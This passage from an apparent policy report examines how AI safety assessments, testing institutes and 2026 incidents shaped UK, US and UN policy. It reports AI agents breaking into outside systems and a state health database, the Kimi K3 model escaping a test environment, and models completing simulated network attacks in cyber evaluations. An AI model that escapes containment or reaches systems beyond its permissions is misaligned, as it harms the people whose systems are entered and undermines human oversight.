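Each host chose its summit's focus. The UK called its meeting a safety summit. South Korea made safety one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity, so the agenda had begun to widen even at the summit that made the most use of the science. France held an "action" summit with five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India called its meeting an "impact" summit.

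Hosts also wanted investment. NewsX (2026) reported that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the New Delhi summit a "grand success" and said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. A government courting AI companies has a reason not to dwell on the dangers of their products, but nothing in the summit texts shows that this is why the report went unmentioned.

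The New Delhi summit was also the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration opens with the principle of "welfare for all, happiness of all" and states that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". For a country with few data centres and little AI in its own languages, being left out of those benefits may seem a more immediate danger than losing control of a frontier model.

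This priority does not conflict with the science, and the UN panel later reported on the same inequalities. But the *International AI Safety Report* had by then narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier. Part of the mismatch in New Delhi arose because the scientists had written mainly about dangers, while many of the governments wanted to know how to get access. A summit could have dealt with both, as the Seoul ministers had tried to do.

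### The United States and the assessments

Under President Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It also convened the UN Security Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Its position changed after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. At a Council debate that September, which Bengio also briefed, US officials rejected global governance of AI, according to a United Nations (2025) transcript.

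In February 2026 the US declined to endorse the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, although Time magazine reported that US officials had commented on earlier drafts. The administration gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

The US let the resolution that created the UN panel pass by consensus in August 2025. But when the General Assembly approved the panel's forty members the following February, by 117 votes to 2, the United States and Paraguay voted against. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

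That is an argument about who may govern AI, and a government could make it while accepting everything the scientists found. It applies less well to the assessments themselves, because neither body can govern anything and both avoid recommendations. The administration may worry that the assessments could help lead to treaties, as climate assessments did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came close to saying so in September 2026, when he warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026, by New York University's Center on International Cooperation). *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Trump had given another reason the day before, saying the US would reject efforts to control the technology while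 it was trying to win the race with China.

### Geneva and the Security Council

The UN panel's preliminary report came out only days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, so delegations had little time to read a long document. Guterres urged leaders to use the evidence "to act together, and without delay", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Dialogue delivered the panel's findings to governments, but it is a forum for discussion and cannot make rules.

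On 23 September, after a series of incidents, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over the five days of the July break-in, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outsiders' systems during tests. While the Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a state database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

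France, which held the Council's presidency, invited Bengio to speak alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The four disagreed about a good deal, but three asked for shared systems to report AI incidents and the fourth, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, wanted stronger global standards for disclosing them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out their proposals. Delangue suggested making companies share full records of what their agents had done. He also warned against letting fear-based accounts of AI drive decisions, and saw a greater danger in a few companies and countries holding most of the power. Incident reporting is an evidence-seeking policy, so a government could support it without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

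Several governments accepted the general warning. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. This is close to the UN panel's central finding about safeguards. The UK's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI central to the G20's discussions when the UK leads the group in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards. But at least in his speech, Miliband gave more weight to a warning from the companies that build the systems than to one from independent scientists, citing technology executives who "are telling us in stark terms" that the world cannot leave the problem to them.

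Other members agreed on less. China's ambassador called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security, and China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Russia's delegate wanted human control of AI but thought each state should decide on its own controls. Kratsios said that concerns about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with new global structures, and that the US wanted its allies to share in the technology's benefits.

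The most concrete result of those weeks was what the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal between the US and China on AI incidents, made outside the UN. Bengio's speech to the Council cannot explain the deal, because the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had spoken of a possible "notification mechanism" before the Council met. The incidents themselves and President Xi's state visit to Washington are likelier causes. Still, the deal resembles what the scientists wanted, even though one of the two governments had just rejected global governance. Rivals may find it easier to warn each other about accidents than to accept common rules.

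### How the scientists judged the response

Bengio's public judgements became harsher during 2026. In February, before the launch of the second edition, he said that AI was advancing much faster than ways of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He expected no treaties from the New Delhi summit but thought such meetings helped countries coordinate informally. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he told Transformer that growing evidence of risk made him more optimistic about international agreement, because each country would want the others to follow rules too. He compared this to managing nuclear risks. He was speaking as a researcher rather than as the report's chair.

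In March he joined a more direct appeal, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), published by The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, with leading AI researchers. They called the gap in governance a crisis and rejected three reasons for not regulating: that technology moves too quickly, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They also wanted AI safety to cover social, political and economic effects. Kenya's special envoy on technology and a Chinese researcher, Yi Zeng, signed it, so demands for stronger rules do not come only from rich Western countries.

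*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called for governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance. Bengio said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to release. He rejected the companies' claim that a race prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the behaviour in question.

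The UN panel has recommended none of these measures. But Bengio spoke as its co-chair, and he and the other co-chair, Maria Ressa, had signed the Elders' declaration within weeks of their election. In Tran and colleagues' terms, the co-chairs were acting as issue advocates while leading a body of honest brokers. They are entitled to their opinions, and scientists who believe a danger is imminent have good reason to say so. But their advocacy makes it easier for a hostile government to treat the panel's findings as part of a campaign, and the US already suspects that scientific dialogue leads to global rules.

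By October, Bengio was appealing to AI company employees as well as governments. In an open letter in Transformer, Bengio (2026) urged employees who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. He had expected more evidence to bring countries together. Incidents over the summer had provided that evidence, but he wrote that he did not believe sufficient regulation would come in time "even while the companies ask for it".

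Bengio's letter is awkward because it asked employees to leave companies in a field where his own organisation needed staff. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that groups like it lacked "time, and people like you". He also reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. These two governments had responded to the warnings by funding research, which is a real decision but does not restrict any developer.

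### The case for slow influence

Weiss thought slow, conceptual influence was the most common kind, and a summit text is a poor place to look for it. The Center on International Cooperation makes a similar case for the Security Council in *Aware but Unwired* (2026). When states keep using an idea such as "meaningful human control" in debates and resolutions, opposing positions become harder to defend. Over time the idea can enter a treaty or become part of customary international law, which grows out of what states do and what they believe the law requires.

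There are signs of such a change. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. In the Council, the British, French and Russian representatives all treated control over AI as a matter for governments, but disagreed about which governments should exercise it and how.

It is much less clear that the assessments brought this about. Governments had other reasons to worry, including the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the break-ins of 2026. The scientists' contribution may have been to supply the vocabulary and vouch for the evidence, as Bengio did at the Council. Their influence also hasn't grown steadily. Governments wrote more about catastrophic risk in 2023 and 2024 than they did in Paris or New Delhi, and officials who had formed a view of the problem lost elections to others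 who saw it differently.

The UN also lacks routines that would help the ideas last. *Aware but Unwired* describes a Security Council with no systematic way to draw on the scientific bodies the rest of the UN has built, so whether it hears from them depends on which country holds the presidency. A new permanent body would need a consensus that the Council's five permanent members lack. Regular technical briefings would be easier to arrange, and would spare each new set of diplomats from starting again. Even then, customary law usually takes years to form, and the UN panel has found that safeguards are already falling behind.

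## What can government testing institutes do with what they find?

While international assessments review existing research, testing institutes produce their own findings, sometimes about unreleased models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, can pass these findings to the developer, to ministers or to the public. But neither can order a developer to fix or withhold a model, so they rely on others to act on the findings.

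### How a testing institute works

An institute first needs access to the model, which CAISI gets through voluntary agreements. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

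Developers frequently give evaluators versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, which lets them measure abilities that the public version's refusals might hide. Evaluators can test the safeguards separately by trying to get past them. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the US agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators also test models after release, which may be their only chance if a developer has no agreement with them.

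The institute gives the developer private feedback so that the developer can fix problems before release. Transformer noted in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. Fixing such vulnerabilities may be the most direct result of an institute's work. It does not appear on the five-step scale because the developer, not a government, decides which problems to fix.

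Staff also brief ministers and other agencies, which have powers the institute lacks. The institute publishes some results, which lets outside researchers check the work and helps businesses decide which models to avoid.

### One evaluation and its consequences

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights for download by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

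One test had 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code engine into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target's machine. The leading models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

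The other test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the leading US models reached step 28.5 on average. Because the simulated network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it, the evaluators concluded only that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in.

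Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that deals with China, quoted the finding about safeguards in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna (2026) added that K3 had since escaped from a test environment onto the open internet, and asked how the department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models.

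The finding had reached step two of the scale, because a legislator had cited it. It could hardly have gone further with Moonshot itself, because neither institute has authority over a Chinese company. It may have had some conceptual use, since officials who had assumed that only a few closed American models could carry out such an attack now had evidence that a downloadable model sometimes could.

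### The UK's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and a later government renamed it the AI Security Institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with attracting technical experts who could earn more in industry. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect.

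At the start of 2026, the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged that department with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The merger put AI testing under a minister who is also responsible for business growth. But the institute has close links to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

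The UK institute is much larger than CAISI. The Associated Press reported that CAISI's $10 million budget was about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which implies about $80 million a year for the UK (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Transformer included a government loan in CAISI's funding and put the UK institute's funding at almost six times as much, or nearly $90 million. It also reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff.

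One of the institute's main findings in 2026 concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. It was the first model to complete the simulated network attack later used on K3, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged about 16 of the 32 steps in the network attack. K3 averaged 17 in July, which suggests that an open-weight model had roughly caught up with the spring's second-best model within months, though the institute may not have run the two tests in exactly the same way.

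The institute's directors gave a much broader warning on 29 November, in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Though "highly uncertain", they believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

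The letter's main warning is a judgement about where AI development is heading. Other evaluators could reproduce the network attack result, but nobody can yet check this judgement, so ministers have to decide how far to trust the people who made it.

### The ten gaps

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined what the government could do with such evidence. It praised the institute's work but stressed that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

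The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Half of them affect whether the government gets evidence in the first place.

| What the government needs to do | Gaps the committee found |
|---|---|
| Get evidence | No statutory powers of access to models; no independent verification of safety claims; no proof of safety before release; no mandatory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers |
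| Judge it | No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds |
| Act on it | No power to restrict or halt deployment; too few controls on training, containment and use inside companies; too few safeguards for irreversible releases; inadequate liability and redress |

Even good evidence is hard to use without agreed thresholds. K3 completed the network attack in one attempt out of ten, but the UK has no agreed level at which such a result would be unacceptable. The Seoul ministers had hoped to work out such thresholds in 2024. The committee says that a government that answers to Parliament must decide which risks to accept, so the institute cannot set the thresholds by itself.

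The lack of power to halt deployment matters most if a company rejects the institute's findings. The institute could tell ministers that a model was dangerous, and ministers could ask the company to delay its release, but they would have no specific power to require a delay.

The government normally has two months to reply to a committee's report, but Burnham responded to many of the same concerns much sooner, when he appeared before senior MPs on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government would seek international agreement on four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI and asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The Budget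 had provided another £500 million, to be shared between testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

The principles cover incident reporting and independent verification, which were two of the ten gaps. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote the report, told Burnham that the principles echoed many of the committee's own. But the announcement included no legal right of access to models and no power to stop a release. Burnham asked companies to be transparent but did not say he would compel them.

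Burnham read parts of the institute's letter aloud and said his intervention had come partly from the institute, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The letter cannot have prompted the plan for the G20, because Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda and received the letter only the day before he spoke. He also credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and he was speaking days after a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry that he believed AI had assisted. The institute may well have persuaded him earlier, in private. He probably used the letter mainly to explain and justify a decision he had already made. This was symbolic use, but it put the institute's warning on the public record.

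### Would a legal right of access help?

The UK institute relies on goodwill for access to models, and it has gone without access at least twice. In 2024 MPs reported that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release, contrary to what was agreed at Bletchley (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days.

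A law could make a reluctant developer hand over its model. Such a law might have been less useful in September, when US companies would have had to choose between British law and a request from their own government. American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, and they are largely beyond the UK's jurisdiction. The UK could make testing a condition of sale, but a developer could then delay or skip its UK launch.

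Requiring developers by law to provide models could also damage the cooperation that makes the tests useful. Developers now voluntarily provide versions of their models without safeguards. If required to, they might supply only what the law specified, and their engineers might be less frank with evaluators whose findings could lead to a penalty. The committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation as well as fill the gaps in the law.

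Parliament could require developers to meet a minimum, such as giving access before release and reporting serious incidents, and have a separate regulator enforce it. The institute could still negotiate access beyond that minimum. Developers would probably become somewhat more guarded, because they would expect the regulator to see the results, but that is a smaller loss than having no test at all when a company or another government objects.

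### The US centre's changing role

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new remit. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and that these would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and compare American AI with that of adversaries. It would also represent US interests against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

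Foreign officials may suspect that an agency charged with defending American companies abroad will be harder on Chinese models than on American ones when testing them. The UK institute's involvement made the K3 results easier to trust.

By October 2026 the administration had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Congress still budgeted $10 million a year for the centre, though a loan spread over two years brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

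The centre's leadership was unstable too. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left soon after Trump took office in 2025 (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Unnamed officials said nobody had told them of the appointment, but Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, then became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

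### The halt to public reports

Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal first reported on 9 June 2026 that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The pause was to last while officials carried out a new executive order on AI, according to the summary of Ramkumar's article in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction, which came as officials grew more worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its findings within government.

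CAISI published the K3 assessment in July and updated it in August, so the halt was only partial. But Khanna complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI plan had directed it to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". In November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Some secrecy is easy to defend. An evaluation may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or show criminals which model would serve them best. Evaluators may also rely on classified knowledge of weapons to design their tests.

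Secrecy also prevents anyone outside government from checking the work, so officials could announce only the reassuring results without outsiders knowing. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supports the administration's efforts to secure critical systems, asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's earlier reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

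Evaluators can often withhold dangerous details and still publish their main results. The K3 assessment gave scores and described how far the model got in the attacks without explaining how to carry them out. The UK institute published results for Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that had alarmed US officials. An institute can also wait until a developer has fixed a flaw before describing it. Security is therefore a much better reason to edit or delay reports than to stop them.

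### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, gave the Associated Press a vaguer account, saying the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

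Events in June help explain why someone who cares about the science might welcome the move. Ramkumar explained in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that the administration had told Anthropic its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were not safe for the public and had to be shut off. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came from a struggle among senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders. Evaluators who work in the White House would at least have a better chance of being heard, and they might also get more money.

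The danger is that their new managers could then control what they say. Cairncross had already helped stop the centre's public reports, and the White House had removed one director within days. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, fears that evaluations could become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield" (quoted by Goldman).

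The UK institute is also close to its head of government, and Burnham had its warning published the day after he received it, so an institute with close ties to government can still have its findings made public. But Burnham agreed with the warning and wanted other countries to hear it. Finding a serious fault in a model the government was about to buy, or in one from a company that ministers were courting for investment, would be a better test of the institute's independence.

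In the US, a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. That would make the centre harder to abolish, though nobody would have to follow its advice. Congress could protect it further by guaranteeing its right to publish, except for dangerous details, so that it could work closely with the White House without needing permission to report an unwelcome result.

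## Did research or incidents change United States federal policy in 2026?

In early 2025 the Trump administration treated AI safety mainly as an obstacle to American industry. By October 2026 it was asking developers to let security agencies test their models before release and warning them to report incidents promptly. Independent research was probably not the main reason for the change. Officials reacted first to an announcement by one company, Anthropic, and later to incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments. Advisers and executives who opposed regulation also strongly influenced how far the government went.

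The table lists the main federal steps of 2026. None of them puts a legal duty on developers.

| Date in 2026 | Federal step | Likeliest cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing | An existing programme, perhaps hastened by Anthropic's announcement | Weak |
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity | Fear of losing ground to China, and industry opposition | Strong |
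| 2 June | Trump signs a milder order | Anthropic's announcement, with lobbying over the terms | Fairly strong |
| August | Officials finish a testing framework but do not publish it | The June order called for a framework | Strong, though the reason for secrecy is unknown |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord | The summer's incidents, with midterm elections close | Weak, mostly timing |
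| October | A new task force orders a report on AI risks | The same incidents | Moderate |

### The position in early 2025

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to give the government the results of their own safety tests before releasing new models. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He also told senior officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). In February 2025, Vice-President Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to discuss AI safety. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, later told the news site NOTUS that the White House had "actually rejected" safety as a concern in this period.

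The administration had inherited a set of safety measures and thrown them out. When the White House discussed testing rules again in the spring of 2026, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* pointed out that many of the ideas had already been in Biden's order. Those ideas were more than two years old, so something else must have changed officials' minds.

### Mythos and the policy reaction

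In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker, called "zero-day" vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to trusted partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected companies and agencies.

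Officials responded quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these events and traces the June order to Mythos. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Mythos also partly inspired the version of the order that Trump cancelled in May.

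The national cyber director's office also held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups. The office was considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests on models that federal, state and local governments use. Officials looked for ways around the government's ban on Anthropic products so that agencies could use Mythos.

Mythos accounts for only part of the change in federal policy. One of the two people who described the Pentagon plan to Axios said that work on it had begun before the model's release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026) that extended a CAISI programme that predated Mythos. Anthropic's announcement probably gave new urgency to people in government who already wanted more testing and weakened the position of those who did not.

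### Why the announcement had more effect than earlier warnings

Two months before Mythos, the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Some US officials had seen drafts, but the administration showed no public sign of changing its cyber policy in response.

One difference is that the report described a trend, whereas Anthropic described a particular model and the software it could break into. Banks and government departments ran that software. Officials had to decide quickly who should get the model and which flaws to fix first. This comes close to meeting Weiss's conditions for research to settle a policy, since officials faced a definite decision and got the information while they were still making it.

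Anthropic could also offer federal agencies access to Mythos, which they could use to find weaknesses in their own systems, while Bengio and his colleagues could offer only a review of the evidence. According to CSIS, the agencies "scrambled" to get that access.

Independent tests of Mythos by the UK's AI Security Institute gave officials a reason to think that Anthropic's claims about it were more than advertising. But neither Axios nor CSIS mentions this evaluation in explaining how the order came about. Testing institutes often share results with other governments, so the evaluation may have influenced US officials in private, but there is no public evidence that it did.

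The order's content also suggests that Mythos was its main source. The international assessments covered biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking, while the order's tests cover only "advanced cyber capabilities". The order also gives the Treasury the lead on a new centre for finding and fixing software flaws, although most of the government's cyber expertise is in other departments. CSIS connects this choice to Bessent's part in the response to Mythos. An order based on the assessments would probably have covered more risks, though officials may have thought CAISI's existing work on biological weapons was enough.

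Research may still have helped officials understand what Anthropic was telling them. In its summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can find unknown vulnerabilities and carry out complex cyber operations "with minimal human input". Evaluators had been measuring these abilities for at least a year, and a committee of the president's party now presented them as fact. This looks like conceptual use, but the politicians could equally have learned about these abilities from Anthropic.

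### The cancelled signing

The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May with executives from leading AI, technology and cybersecurity companies. Trump called it off at the last minute. He told reporters that the US was ahead of China and that he did not want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", Newsday reported.

CSIS also attributes the cancellation to opposition from technology executives and concerns among senior advisers. One of these advisers was David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", who still advised the president from outside. Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* that Sacks had become involved shortly before the cancellation, but that Trump "was also not keen" on the text. China's state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that White House staff had believed Sacks supported the order. The following week,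 Sacks wrote on X that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and called for removing hurdles, including those that state legislatures had created.

Trump's own view is hard to separate from the lobbying because both rested on the same argument about China. If he already held that view, he would not have needed much persuading. But the cancellation came after staff had settled on a text and invited guests, which suggests that the late objections made a difference.

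### What lobbying changed in the order

Twelve days later Trump signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony. The leaked draft had given the government 90 days to examine a model before its developer shared it with outside partners. The final order allows up to 30 days, which is the clearest change from the draft. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the reduction "the AI industry's latest victory".

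A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day period, the voluntary terms and the restriction to advanced models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had also pushed for the final order's clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing.

This is better evidence of influence than there is for any independent researcher, because it connects named people to particular wording. It still depends on an anonymous source, who may have exaggerated Sacks's role. The claim about voluntary terms is also weaker than it sounds, because CSIS compared the final order with the leaked draft and says the draft also proposed only voluntary sharing. Some officials had wanted mandatory testing, so Sacks may have defeated a stricter proposal before staff wrote the draft, or he may only have defended terms already in it.

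However, CSIS notes that polls showed Americans overwhelmingly wanted the federal government to regulate AI, even if that meant somewhat less innovation, and midterm elections were due in November. If electoral pressure had decided the terms, the final order would probably have been stricter than the draft.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for AI models' cyber abilities. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) names the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. After consulting others, the NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

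A developer may then ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard. If it does, the developer may give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to let the partners find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so agencies may have more than 30 days with it before the public can use it.

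People disagreed about how much the order changed. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation called the order "an immense shift" in tone, and Cameron described a fundamental change from the hands-off approach. CSIS thought concern about Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little, since most of the major developers had already agreed to CAISI testing. Both judgements are defensible, because officials who had dismissed safety now accepted that new models could threaten national security, but they asked developers for little more than the largest ones were already giving.

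In the same month, the administration went much further with Anthropic, making it shut off two new models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how this action affects companies' willingness to comply. A developer that volunteers a model for testing now has reason to fear an order to withdraw it, which could make it more careful or less open.

### The case for voluntary terms and secret tests

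Because the scheme is voluntary, the administration could begin without waiting for Congress, and developers who cooperate may share information that a legal duty would not cover. However, it works less well for companies that would need to be compelled. The Congressional Research Service thinks that early access could help agencies find vulnerabilities and possible abuses sooner. It also sees gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short.

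There are good reasons to classify some of the tests. They may use attack methods that intelligence agencies want to keep secret, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Mingyan (Iris) Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Other agencies help build the tests and advise the director, but nobody outside the process checks the result. Liu also criticises the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get early access to some of the most powerful models.

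Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, assess the tests, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and relevant expertise, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

This answers the secrecy argument, because the checkers would have security clearance. It would add time and cost to a review that may last only 30 days. The centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government. They could catch technical errors but might hesitate to challenge an important client publicly.

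### The unpublished framework

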